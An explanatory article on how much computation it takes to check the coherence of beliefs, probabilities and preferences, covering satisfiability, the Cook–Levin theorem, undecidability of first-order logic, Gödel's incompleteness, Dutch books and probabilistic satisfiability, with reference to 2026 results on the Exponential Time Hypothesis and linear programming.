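# The computational cost of keeping large sets of beliefs and preferences coherent

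## What coherence requires and how the cost of checking it is measured

A collection of beliefs, degrees of belief or preferences is coherent when its members fit together. Philosophers and economists commonly treat coherence as a minimum condition on rational thought, because an agent that violates it has made a mistake whatever the facts are. An agent here is anything that holds beliefs or preferences and acts on them, such as a person or a computer program. Checking coherence is easy for a small collection but may be hard for a large one, and computer scientists have proved theorems about how much computation it takes.

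Coherence is hard to check because examining beliefs singly and in pairs can miss an inconsistency. Suppose someone believes that the keys are in the coat or in the car, that they are not in the coat, and that they are not in the car. Any two of these beliefs can be true together. The first and second are both true if the keys are in the car, the first and third if they are in the coat, and the second and third if they are on the kitchen table. But the three cannot all be true.

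Checking every group of three beliefs would catch this conflict, but similar conflicts can involve more beliefs. For example, someone might believe that the keys are in one of ten places and also hold ten separate beliefs, each ruling out a different one of those places. The eleven beliefs can't all be true together, but any ten of them can. For any group size, some belief set contains a conflict that can be found only by checking a larger group. Guaranteeing that a set contains no conflict therefore requires checking the whole set together.

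### Three kinds of coherence

A belief set is all the statements an agent accepts at one time, and it is *consistent* if they could all be true together. The three beliefs about the keys are inconsistent. Consistency is a weaker requirement than truth, since a set of false beliefs can be consistent.

Many beliefs come in degrees, and for these the corresponding property is *probabilistic coherence*, which means that a single probability distribution could produce all the degrees of belief in the set. Suppose that exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and a voter gives them chances of 50, 40 and 30 percent. These add up to 120 percent, so no distribution fits them. Here too, each pair is coherent on its own, because the third candidate could have whatever is left of the 100 percent. Consistency is the special case in which every degree of belief is 100 percent.

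An agent has *preference coherence* when a single ranking of the options could produce all of its preferences. A diner who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea has no such ranking because the preferences form a cycle, even though any two of them fit a ranking.

In each example, coherence places a condition, called a *constraint*, on a particular group of items. The three chances must sum to 100 percent, and the three preferences must not form a cycle. There can be far more constraints than items. An agent with a preference between every two of 100 options has 4,950 preferences, and those options form 161,700 groups of three, each of which could contain a cycle.

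### Counting steps

Computer scientists measure how much computation a task requires by counting the elementary steps an algorithm takes, as a function of the size of its input. They count steps instead of seconds because seconds depend on the machine. For a belief set, the input is the list of beliefs, and its size is the length of that list in symbols. The most important measure is how fast the number of steps grows as the list gets longer.

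The number of steps grows polynomially if it is bounded by some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. It grows exponentially if each fixed addition to the input multiplies it, as when one more item doubles the number of steps. The obvious way to test consistency is to list the basic propositions that the beliefs mention, such as A and B above, and try every combination of true and false. There are 2ⁿ combinations for *n* propositions, so the number of steps grows exponentially.

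| *n* | *n*² steps | *n*³ steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps at a billion a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps little against the exponential column. A machine a thousand times faster gets through about ten more propositions in the same time.

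Checking beliefs for coherence can take far less computation when the beliefs split into unrelated groups. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, treat propositions as on/off switches and beliefs as rules about them. If 100 switches divide into two groups of 50 and no rule mentions switches from both groups, two searches of about 10¹⁵ settings each replace one search of about 10³⁰. An agent benefits in this way if its beliefs about cooking have no bearing on its beliefs about geology. Dias and Lima point out that hard puzzles typically do not split like this, because their rules link the switches closely together.

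There may be a fundamentally better method than trying everything. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies such questions, sorts problems into classes. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains those whose "yes" answers have short certificates, pieces of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For the question "is this belief set consistent?", a certificate is an assignment of true and false to the basic propositions that makes every belief true. An algorithm can check it by going through the beliefs one at a time.

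To justify a "no" answer, one has to show that every assignment fails, and no one knows a kind of short certificate that does this for all inconsistent sets. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a case with the same asymmetry. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden, and anyone with the map data could check its length. Proving that no shorter route existed took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single computer.

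A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. A problem that is NP-hard and also belongs to NP is *NP-complete*. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, for which nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups. Either that problem, the travelling salesman problem and tens of thousands of others all have fast algorithms, or none of them does. These problems include satisfiability, the problem of checking whether statements built with "and", "or" and "not" are consistent.

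Some problems are *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm solves them in all cases, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. If some program H always answered correctly, a programmer could write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if H's answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, whatever H answers about D is wrong, so H cannot exist. This proof does not depend on how fast H runs or on whether P equals NP.

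### What an NP-hardness result establishes

Assuming P ≠ NP, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem gives the right answer on every input in polynomial time. If P = NP, every NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

As of early December 2026, nobody had proved whether P equals NP. Most researchers suspect that the two classes differ, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), but they disagree about how near a proof is. Fortnow wrote on 3 December that he believes P ≠ NP and does not expect a human or a machine to prove it in his lifetime. A week earlier, Scott Aaronson, another leading complexity theorist, wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. AI systems had just proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart that does not settle the original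 question. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that a proof is hard to find because it must rule out every possible fast algorithm, including those that don't resemble a search, and nobody knows how to reason about fast algorithms in general except by simulating them.

Researchers sometimes prove that a problem belongs to an easier class than was previously known. According to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021), testing whether a number is prime has been known to be in NP since the mid-1970s, and three computer scientists in Kanpur showed in 2002 that it is also in P. No one has shown that an NP-complete problem is in P, and a proof for one would put all the others in P too.

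Even if P ≠ NP, the conclusion applies only to the worst case, the hardest input of a given size. An algorithm may fail on a few contrived belief sets and still quickly handle every set that a real agent holds. How often hard problems are hard is a research question. Fortnow notes that programs could work well on all the cases people care about even if P ≠ NP, and that if P = NP, the algorithm could still be too slow for anyone to use.

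NP-hardness also doesn't determine how slow the best algorithm must be. Theorists long relied on a stronger assumption for that, the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999. If it were true, satisfiability with at most three propositions in each statement (3-SAT) would take at least 2^(δ*n*) steps for some fixed δ above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms whose exponent grows like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction of *n*.

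The refutation has surprisingly little effect on how much computation it takes to check beliefs. The new exponent still outgrows *n*^0.99, and Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many of the old lower bounds survive, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990 that remains plausible. There is also no practical gain. Dias and Lima calculate that, for puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, OpenAI's proof guarantees an improvement on brute force only once the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm and still found that, in a favourable case, it overtakes the best existing methods only at about 2⁴²⁰ statements, a number with 127 digits. An asymptotic bound describes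 growth as inputs become arbitrarily large, so it does not determine how hard it is to check a belief set of any particular size. For the same reason, an NP-hardness theorem alone does not show that checking 1,000 beliefs is infeasible.

We also can't estimate how many conflicts an agent has from a theorem about how hard it is to check for coherence. If an agent calculates all its degrees of belief from one stored probability distribution, they will be coherent without any checking, though storing the full table for 100 propositions would take about 10³⁰ entries. An agent can also find a conflict and fail to repair it.

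### Any conflict, how many, and how many for each belief

Many hardness theorems concern the yes-or-no question of whether a set contains any conflict. The answer is almost useless for comparing agents with many beliefs, because a set of a million beliefs is inconsistent whether it contains one conflicting trio or a thousand. If every large belief set contains at least one conflict, as seems likely for people, the test can't distinguish careful agents from careless ones.

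*Absolute incoherence* is the total number of an agent's conflicts, or their total size where they have one (the voter's chances overshoot by 20 points). One natural way to count conflicts is to count each conflicting group that would become consistent if any one member were removed, so the keys example has one conflict. Another is to count the fewest beliefs the agent would have to give up to become consistent. These counts can differ widely. If someone believes that today is Tuesday and holds fifty other beliefs that each imply it is Wednesday, the first count is fifty and the second is one.

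*Relative incoherence* divides the number of conflicts by the number of beliefs or the number of constraints, and the choice of divisor can reverse a comparison. For example, suppose one agent has 100 beliefs and 2 conflicts, another has 10,000 beliefs and 1,000 conflicts, and, for simplicity, every pair of beliefs carries one constraint. The larger agent has 0.1 conflicts per belief and the smaller one 0.02, so the larger agent is five times worse per belief. But the larger agent has about 50 million constraints and the smaller one 4,950, so the larger agent is about twenty times better per constraint.

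More capable agents tend to know more, which gives their beliefs more ways to conflict. They also tend to have more computing power and better methods for finding and repairing conflicts. Whether to expect more or less incoherence from them depends on whether the possible conflicts grow faster than the ability to repair them, and on whether conflicts are counted in total, per belief or per constraint. The total can rise with capability while the rate falls, so evidence for one is not in itself evidence against the other.

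## Theorems on beliefs held as simply true or false

The oldest theorems about checking coherence concern beliefs that an agent either accepts or doesn't. Such beliefs are coherent if they are consistent, and how much computation it takes to check this depends on what the agent's language can express. A plain list of facts takes almost no computation to check, but no algorithm can check every set of beliefs that use "all" and "some".

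### Checking consistency is the satisfiability problem

Propositional logic is the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". It builds statements from basic propositions such as "Ann is at table 1". An assignment makes each basic proposition true or false, which determines whether each longer statement is true. "A or B" is false only when A and B are both false. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it means the same as "not A, or B".

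*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) defines a finite set of beliefs as consistent when the single statement formed by joining them with "and" is consistent. An assignment of truth values makes that statement true exactly when it makes every belief true. Checking whether the beliefs could all be true together is therefore an instance of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes a statement true. Any single statement is also a belief set with one member, so a fast method for either problem would be a fast method for the other.

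An agent that could always detect inconsistency could also work out whether any given statement follows from its beliefs, because a belief set implies a statement C exactly when adding "not C" makes the set inconsistent. The standard logics of knowledge and belief assume that agents have this ability. As van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out, this is a strong assumption. Under mild conditions, it implies that an agent who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar also knows what day of the week 26 July 5018 will be.

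### A seating plan written as beliefs

Checking whether ordinary beliefs are consistent can be a hard problem. Suppose a wedding host has three tables, and some pairs of guests have quarrelled and must not share a table. For each guest, the host has a belief such as "Ann is at table 1, table 2 or table 3". For each quarrel, the host has three more beliefs, one for each table, such as "if Ann is at table 1, Ben is not at table 1". These beliefs are consistent exactly when some seating plan keeps every quarrelling pair apart.

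If four guests have all quarrelled with one another, there are six quarrels and 22 beliefs. The beliefs are inconsistent because four enemies need separate tables and there are only three. All 22 are needed for the conflict. Without the belief that Dan has a table, the other three guests could take one each. Without the belief that Ben avoids table 1 if Ann is there, the two of them could share it.

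Other conflicts are harder to see. Suppose five guests form a ring in which each has quarrelled with the next, and a sixth guest, Finn, has quarrelled with all five. No four of them are all enemies of one another. But Finn needs a table to himself, so the guests in the ring must alternate between the other two tables, which is impossible with five people. The host's 36 beliefs are therefore inconsistent. If the ring had six guests, the beliefs would be consistent.

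Mathematicians call this problem three-colouring a graph, and it is NP-complete. Each guest is a point, each quarrel is a line between two points, and each table is a colour.

### The Cook–Levin theorem

Stephen Cook proved in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971) that every problem in NP can be restated as a question about propositional statements. Leonid Levin independently proved the same result and published it in 1973. The proof describes a computer's activity as a set of beliefs.

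Take any problem in NP, such as whether a round trip through a list of cities exists within a given distance. By the definition of NP, some program can check a proposed answer in polynomial time. Imagine this program running on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape divided into squares. Cook used three kinds of basic proposition to describe such a run:

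- square *s* contains symbol *i* at step *t*;
- the machine is in internal state *i* at step *t*;
- the machine is reading square *s* at step *t*.

A run of *T* steps can reach at most *T* squares, so the number of propositions grows roughly as *T*². Describing a 1,000-step run of a machine with 4 symbols and 10 states takes about 5 million propositions.

The next task is to write down the conditions for a proper run. At each step the machine reads exactly one square, each square holds exactly one symbol, and the machine is in exactly one state. The tape begins with the list of cities and the distance. Each step follows from the one before by the machine's rules, for example "if the machine is in state 2 at step 7 and reads a 1 in square 5, it is in state 3 at step 8". The machine accepts the proposed answer at some step.

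These statements do not specify the proposed answer, so they can all be true together exactly when the program would accept some answer, meaning that the round trip exists. (In Cook's version the machine guesses as it runs, which is equivalent.) Writing the statements takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time test for consistency would solve the original problem in polynomial time too. Satisfiability is therefore NP-hard, and because it is also in NP, it is NP-complete.

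The difficulty remains even when each belief is short. "A or B or C or D" can be split into two shorter statements, "A or B or P" and "not P, or C or D", where P is a new proposition. Some truth value for P makes both new statements true exactly when the original is true. Repeating this step breaks any longer "or" statement into three-part statements. Cook used a version of this trick to show that three-part statements are as hard to deal with as statements of any length.

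### Evidence for consistency and for inconsistency

As with the route through Sweden, it is easier to prove that a solution exists than that none does. A seating plan for 200 guests proves that the host's beliefs are consistent, but proving that no plan exists means ruling out about 10⁹⁵ possible plans. A short argument can sometimes rule them all out, as with the ring of five.

Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that a proof system with a polynomial-length proof of inconsistency for every inconsistent belief set exists if and only if NP = coNP, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates, and coNP contains those whose "no" answers do. Most theorists suspect that the two classes differ. Proving that they differ would also prove P ≠ NP, because for any problem in P the algorithm's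 own run is a short certificate for either answer.

For some methods of reasoning, researchers have proved that short proofs don't always exist. One such method is resolution, which many automated theorem provers use. It combines "A or B" with "not A, or C" to get "B or C", and repeats this step until it reaches a contradiction. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with *n*, the number of holes. The principle is that *n* + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. This is the wedding problem again, with *n* tables and *n* + 1 guests who have all quarrelled with one another.

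A person can see the conflict at once by counting the guests and the tables. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that ordinary textbook proof systems for propositional logic also have polynomial-length proofs of the conflict. So one agent may easily find a conflict that is practically impossible for another to find because it reasons differently. But unless NP = coNP, every method of reasoning leaves some inconsistencies without a short proof.

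### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Checking is harder still when agents have beliefs about one another's beliefs, such as "Ann thinks that Ben thinks dinner is on Sunday". Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the worst-case complexity for agents who are always aware of what they believe and what they don't. The problem remains NP-complete with one agent but is PSPACE-complete with two or more. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

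Checking beliefs becomes harder still if they can mention common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The problem is then complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Because EXPTIME is provably larger than P, no polynomial-time method can check all belief sets of this kind, even if P = NP.

### Beliefs with "all" and "some"

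First-order logic has names for individuals, properties and relations such as "is senior to", and the words "all" and "some". It can therefore express the connection between "every guest has a table" and "Ann has a table", which propositional logic treats as two unrelated propositions.

With these words an agent can hold beliefs that no finite list of cases would satisfy. Consider three beliefs about seniority:

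- For every person there is someone more senior.
- If one person is senior to a second, and the second to a third, then the first is senior to the third.
- Nobody is senior to themselves.

No finite company can satisfy all three beliefs, because going from each person to someone more senior never ends and never returns to anyone already passed. The beliefs are still consistent, because the whole numbers satisfy them if "more senior" means "larger". A method that examined only finite cases could not show this.

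In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would determine whether any given first-order statement is valid, meaning true in every structure, or satisfiable, meaning true in at least one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* quotes them calling this "the main problem of mathematical logic". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

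The proof resembles Cook's, although it came 35 years earlier. For any program, one can write a first-order statement that describes its run. The description uses "for every step" instead of a separate statement for each step, so a short text covers a run of any length. The description ends with the claim that the program never stops. If the program does run forever, its run makes the whole description true, so the description is consistent. If the program stops, say after a thousand steps, following its rules through those steps produces a contradiction. An algorithm that could always determine whether such descriptions are consistent would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

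Kurt Gödel proved in his doctoral thesis of 1930 that a fixed set of rules is enough to derive every valid first-order statement. So if a list of first-order beliefs is inconsistent, those rules lead from the list to a contradiction in finitely many steps, and a program that works through all possible derivations, shortest first, will eventually find it. If the beliefs are consistent, the program never stops, and its failure to find a contradiction so far never shows that there is none. Someone may still prove that a particular belief set is consistent by finding an example in which all the beliefs are true, such as the whole numbers for the beliefs about seniority. But no single method can prove consistency for every consistent set.

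The search also has no computable time limit, as Cook notes. Suppose an agent could calculate, from the length of its beliefs, how many steps the search would need to find any contradiction. It could then run the search for that long and, if nothing turned up, conclude that the beliefs were consistent. That would be a decision procedure, and none exists. Even a short list of beliefs can contain a contradiction that takes an extremely long derivation to reach.

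An agent can avoid undecidability if it knows exactly which individuals exist, because it can then replace "all" with a long "and", and "some" with a long "or". The expansion can be enormous. A rule about any three employees of a 1,000-person firm becomes a billion propositional statements. If the agent knows only that there are finitely many individuals, the problem is undecidable again, but a search can now confirm consistency instead of inconsistency. Trying larger and larger firms will eventually turn up one that fits the beliefs, if any does, but no general method can confirm that none does.

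Another way to make the problem decidable is to give up relations. If beliefs ascribe only properties to individuals, as in "all ravens are black", then *k* properties distinguish at most 2ᵏ kinds of individual, and an algorithm can check every combination of kinds. The problem is still provably outside P, and the agent can no longer say that one thing is larger than another, or that one person is another's mother.

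### Can an agent prove its own consistency?

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, limits an agent's ability to prove from its own beliefs that they are consistent. It applies when the agent's mathematical beliefs are the consequences of a consistent list of axioms that an algorithm can generate and that includes enough arithmetic to encode proofs as numbers and reason about them. The usual axioms for addition, multiplication and induction are more than sufficient for this arithmetic. Axioms that meet these conditions don't imply the statement that no contradiction follows from them, when that statement is written in arithmetic in the standard way.

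The argument uses a statement G that is equivalent to "there is no proof of G from these axioms". If there were a proof of G, the axioms would imply that the proof exists, because checking a proof is a simple calculation. But they would also imply G, and therefore that the proof doesn't exist. So if the axioms are consistent, G has no proof. An agent with enough arithmetic can go through this reasoning itself, so its axioms imply "if these axioms are consistent, then G". If they also implied that they were consistent, they would imply G, which consistent axioms can't do.

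So if an agent meets the first two conditions and proves its own consistency, its axioms are inconsistent. Such a proof would be little evidence of consistency in any case, because inconsistent axioms imply every statement, including their own consistency. If the agent adopts its consistency as a further axiom, the theorem applies to the longer list too, and the agent can't prove that the longer list is consistent.

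The theorem's conditions still allow some consistency proofs. A different set of axioms may be able to prove the agent's axioms consistent. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved ordinary arithmetic consistent by using a form of induction that goes beyond it, though anyone who doubts arithmetic can also doubt that form of induction. The logician Dan Willard constructed weak systems that prove their own consistency, but they don't assume that every two numbers have a product. The theorem also doesn't prevent an agent from checking the host's beliefs about the wedding, since there are finitely many seating plans and the agent can try them all.

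### Kinds of belief that are cheap to check

Some restricted kinds of belief have fast tests that work in every case, and each restriction makes certain things impossible to say.

| Beliefs allowed | Example | A belief that doesn't fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic facts and their denials | "Ben is at table 1" | "Ben is at table 1 or table 2" |
| "Or" statements with at most two parts | "Ben is at table 1 or table 2" | "Ben is at table 1, table 2 or table 3" |
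| Horn rules | "If Ann and Ben are coming, Cora is coming" | "If Ann is coming, Ben or Cora is coming" |

A list of basic facts is inconsistent only if it contains some fact together with its denial. Sorting the list puts the two next to each other, so even a list with millions of entries takes little work to check. An agent whose beliefs are limited to such a list can't express uncertainty between alternatives or state a general rule.

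Two-part statements (logicians call them two-literal clauses) can express simple alternatives and simple rules, since "if A then B" is "not A, or B". Cook observed that this case is in P. This is because combining two of these statements by resolution never produces a longer one. With 100 propositions there are only about 20,000 different statements of at most two parts, so resolution soon stops producing new ones. Three-part statements can combine into four-part statements and then into longer ones, and the number of possible statements grows exponentially.

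At a wedding with only two tables, each of the host's beliefs has two parts. The host can check them by seating one guest, putting everyone that guest has quarrelled with at the other table, and continuing along the chain of quarrels. Each choice forces the next, so the host never has to go back and change one. If two people who have quarrelled end up at the same table, no seating plan exists. This method doesn't work with three tables, because if Ann and Ben have quarrelled, seating Ann at table 1 still leaves two possible tables for Ben.

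Horn rules can have any number of conditions but at most one conclusion, so they include plain facts and prohibitions such as "A and B are not both true". The consistency test starts with the facts and applies every rule whose conditions are met, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeats this until nothing new appears. Suppose an agent believes that Pingu is a penguin, that if Pingu is a penguin he is a bird, that if he is a bird he flies, and that he is not both a penguin and a flier. Applying the two if-then rules produces "Pingu flies", which violates the prohibition, so the beliefs are inconsistent. Every round but the last adds at least one fact, so there can't be more rounds than propositions.

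Horn rules can't express a conclusion that leaves alternatives open, such as that a patient with certain symptoms has either measles or rubella. Checking Horn rules is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a conjecture that such problems are inherently sequential. If so, dividing the work among many processors would not make it dramatically faster in the worst case, because later conclusions depend on earlier ones.

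These guarantees also disappear if an agent mixes the last two kinds of belief, two-part statements and Horn rules. For each proposition A, two two-part statements can define a second proposition A\* as its denial: "A or A\*" and "not both A and A\*". The statement "A or B or C" then means the same as "A\*, B\* and C\* are not all true", which is a Horn prohibition. A mixture of two-part statements and Horn rules can therefore express every three-part statement, and checking whether such a mixture is consistent is NP-complete. An agent that keeps each of its stores of belief in an easy form may still face a hard problem when it checks them together.

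### A limit on methods

All the hardness results in this section concern methods that must work for every belief set of a given kind. For any single belief set, the right answer is either "consistent" or "inconsistent", and a program that prints that word is correct and very fast.

If P ≠ NP, an agent with unrestricted propositional beliefs has to accept that some consistency checks will take too long, allow some wrong answers or failures to answer, or limit itself to beliefs of a simpler form. More computing power lets it check larger sets of beliefs before it has to choose one of these options. With first-order beliefs, no method can always determine whether a set is consistent, even with unlimited time.

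The philosopher Christopher Cherniak used the amount of computation needed to check beliefs by truth table to argue for a lower standard of rationality, but modern satisfiability programs don't build truth tables and can often handle very large inputs. The difficulty of checking a set of beliefs also doesn't determine whether they conflict. A million true beliefs about history are consistent even if nobody could ever check them, while two beliefs that anyone can check at a glance may contradict each other.

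## Theorems on degrees of belief

An agent that is 60 percent sure of something has neither accepted nor rejected it, so a test of consistency doesn't apply directly. Checking whether the agent's degrees of belief fit a single probability distribution is NP-complete, like checking consistency. An agent can avoid this check by calculating all its degrees of belief from one distribution, but the calculations can be just as hard.

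### A set of bets that always loses

Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow, a 70 percent chance that the train will be late, and a 20 percent chance of both. If A is rain and B is a late train, then P(A) = 0.6, P(B) = 0.7 and P(A and B) = 0.2. Any two of these figures are coherent, but the three together are not. Adding P(A) to P(B) counts the cases in which both happen twice, so the chance that at least one happens is

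P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.1.

No probability can exceed 1, so P(A and B) must be at least 0.3. It also can't exceed 0.6, because rain together with a late train is no more likely than rain. Any value from 0.3 to 0.6 is coherent.

In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti described this kind of mistake in terms of bets. Suppose the commuter thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket on A, which pays a dollar if it rains, and will buy or sell at that price. The commuter's fair prices for similar tickets on B and on "A and B" are then 70 cents and 20 cents. A bookmaker sells the commuter tickets on A and on B, and buys a ticket on "A and B" from the commuter. The commuter pays $1.30 and receives $0.20, so is $1.10 down before the day begins.

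| Outcome | Ticket on A | Ticket on B | Owed on "A and B" | Final result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain, late train | +$1 | +$1 | −$1 | −$0.10 |
| Rain, train on time | +$1 | 0 | 0 | −$0.10 |
| Dry, late train | 0 | +$1 | 0 | −$0.10 |
| Dry, train on time | 0 | 0 | 0 | −$1.10 |

The commuter loses at least 10 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. De Finetti showed that a Dutch book exists exactly when the degrees of belief are incoherent. To prove one direction, suppose a single probability distribution produces all the prices. Every bet then has an average gain of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can lose in every outcome.

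The commuter can avoid losing money by refusing to bet, but the three figures still conflict. The size of the loss also depends on the stakes. With $100 tickets it would be at least $10, so anyone who uses guaranteed losses to measure incoherence has to fix the stakes first.

### One unknown for each possible state

The commuter's figures can also be checked with equations. There are four possible states of the world, and each needs a probability. Let *x* be the probability of rain and a late train, *y* of rain only, *z* of a late train only, and *w* of neither. The figures are coherent if these equations have a solution with no negative numbers:

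- *x* + *y* = 0.6
- *x* + *z* = 0.7
- *x* = 0.2
- *x* + *y* + *z* + *w* = 1

The first three equations give *x* = 0.2, *y* = 0.4 and *z* = 0.5. These add up to 1.1, so *w* would have to be −0.1, and no distribution fits.

A problem with linear equations or inequalities and unknowns that can't be negative is called a linear program. When a linear program has no solution, some combination of its constraints always gives a contradiction. Here, adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives *x* + *y* + *z* = 1.1. The Dutch book combines bets in the same way, with the commuter buying tickets on A and B and selling one on "A and B". Incoherent degrees of belief therefore always allow a Dutch book, which is the other half of de Finetti's result.

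Computer scientists call the general problem probabilistic satisfiability, or PSAT. The input is a list of *q* statements built from *n* basic propositions, with a probability for each statement. The task is to decide whether some distribution over the 2ⁿ possible states gives every statement its probability. This requires solving *q* + 1 equations, one for each statement and one making the state probabilities sum to 1. The unknowns are the probabilities of the 2ⁿ states. With 20 degrees of belief about 100 propositions, there are 21 equations in about 10³⁰ unknowns.

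Baioletti, Capotorti and Tulipani (2000) explain in *Elimination of Boolean variables for probabilistic coherence* that de Finetti's coherence check keeps logical relations separate from degrees of belief. The agent takes some relations as certain, such as "if it snows, it is cold", and has degrees of belief about the events they connect. Checking coherence in this form is a special case of PSAT, but still NP-complete.

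### Why the problem is no worse than NP-complete

PSAT is NP-hard because satisfiability is the special case in which every probability is 1. The size of a solution, which assigns a probability to each of 2ⁿ states, doesn't make PSAT much harder than satisfiability. A coherent set of figures always has a solution in which at most *q* + 1 states have a probability above zero, so it can be written down without listing every state, which could take exponential time.

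If a solution uses more states than there are equations, we can shift probability among those states, without changing any of the totals, until one state's probability reaches zero. Repeating this removes states one at a time until at most *q* + 1 are left. For the 20 degrees of belief about 100 propositions, 21 states are enough.

*Generalized probabilistic satisfiability through integer programming* (2015) gives the example of David, who is certain that exactly two of his friends Alice, Bob and Charlie will be at a bar tonight. He gives them probabilities of 6/7, 5/7 and 4/7 of being there. He is incoherent, because the three probabilities must add up to 2 and they add up to 15/7. Lowering Charlie's probability to 3/7 would make them coherent. To prove this, it is enough to assign probabilities to three of the eight possible combinations of who is there: Alice and Bob with probability 4/7,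 Alice and Charlie with 2/7, and Bob and Charlie with 1/7.

Such a list is a short certificate. For each statement, an algorithm can add up the probabilities of the listed states in which it is true and compare the total with the agent's figure. The probabilities don't need an excessive number of digits. PSAT is therefore in NP.

A Dutch book, which shows incoherence, is equally short because it needs at most one bet for each degree of belief. But confirming that a set of bets is a Dutch book requires showing that, taken together, they lose in every possible state. As with inconsistent beliefs, a short argument sometimes covers all the states, but unless NP = coNP, such an argument doesn't always exist.

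Practical programs avoid writing out all the states. In column generation, the program starts with a few states and repeatedly searches for another that would bring the totals closer to the agent's figures. Each search is NP-hard in general, though satisfiability solvers and integer programming can often handle it. The difficulty of test inputs can change abruptly. Baioletti, Capotorti and Tulipani instead remove basic propositions one at a time, which leaves extra numerical constraints to check at the end. Biazzo, Gilio and colleagues showed in *Probabilistic Logic under Coherence* that column generation also works for a more general form of de Finetti's check.

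### Cases where only the coherence check is easy

Checking coherence can be much easier than PSAT if the agent is certain of its rules. Suppose an agent is certain of many rules of the form "if it is a penguin, it is a bird", and has degrees of belief about whether an animal seen in the distance is a penguin, a bird and so on. The penguin rule requires the agent to consider the animal at least as likely to be a bird as a penguin. If the agent's degrees of belief satisfy the corresponding inequality for every rule, they are coherent.

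To see why, suppose we pick a number at random between 0 and 1 and count each proposition as true if the number is no larger than its probability. "Penguin", with probability 0.2, is then true a fifth of the time, and whenever it is true, "bird", with probability 0.5, is true too. Every other rule holds for the same reason, because its conclusion is at least as probable as its premise. The check needs only one comparison per rule.

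PSAT allows the agent to be only 90 percent sure of some of the rules, but the de Finetti check does not. Pretolani (2005), in *Probability Logic and Optimization SAT*, proved that for a class of statements called ideal formulas, the de Finetti check takes linear time while PSAT remains NP-complete. This class includes lists of simple if-then rules like those about penguins.

Adding degrees of belief can make an easy problem hard. A fast algorithm can check whether statements with at most two parts each are consistent, but George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that PSAT is NP-complete even for these statements.

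The wedding host with two tables faces a similar difficulty. The host's beliefs are easy to check if the host is certain which guests must sit apart. But suppose the host thinks each pair among Ann, Ben and Cora has an 80 percent chance of sitting at different tables. Any seating separates at most two of the three pairs, so the three chances can't add up to more than 200 percent, but they add up to 240. With many guests, the host would need to find the largest number of pairs a seating can separate, which is an NP-hard problem known as Max-Cut.

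### Writing out every state

The difficulty of PSAT comes from the number of states. If an agent stores a probability for every state, it can check the table by confirming that no entry is negative and that the entries add up to 1. If it lists the states but has probabilities for only some statements, it can check those probabilities by solving the linear program. Both methods are fast relative to the size of the table, but 30 propositions already require about a billion entries.

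Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programs are solvable in polynomial time. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Khachiyan's bound on the number of arithmetic steps depends partly on how many digits the numbers have. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of steps depends only on the number of unknowns and constraints. Kalai (2026) lists it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* among several major advances in linear programming released that day.

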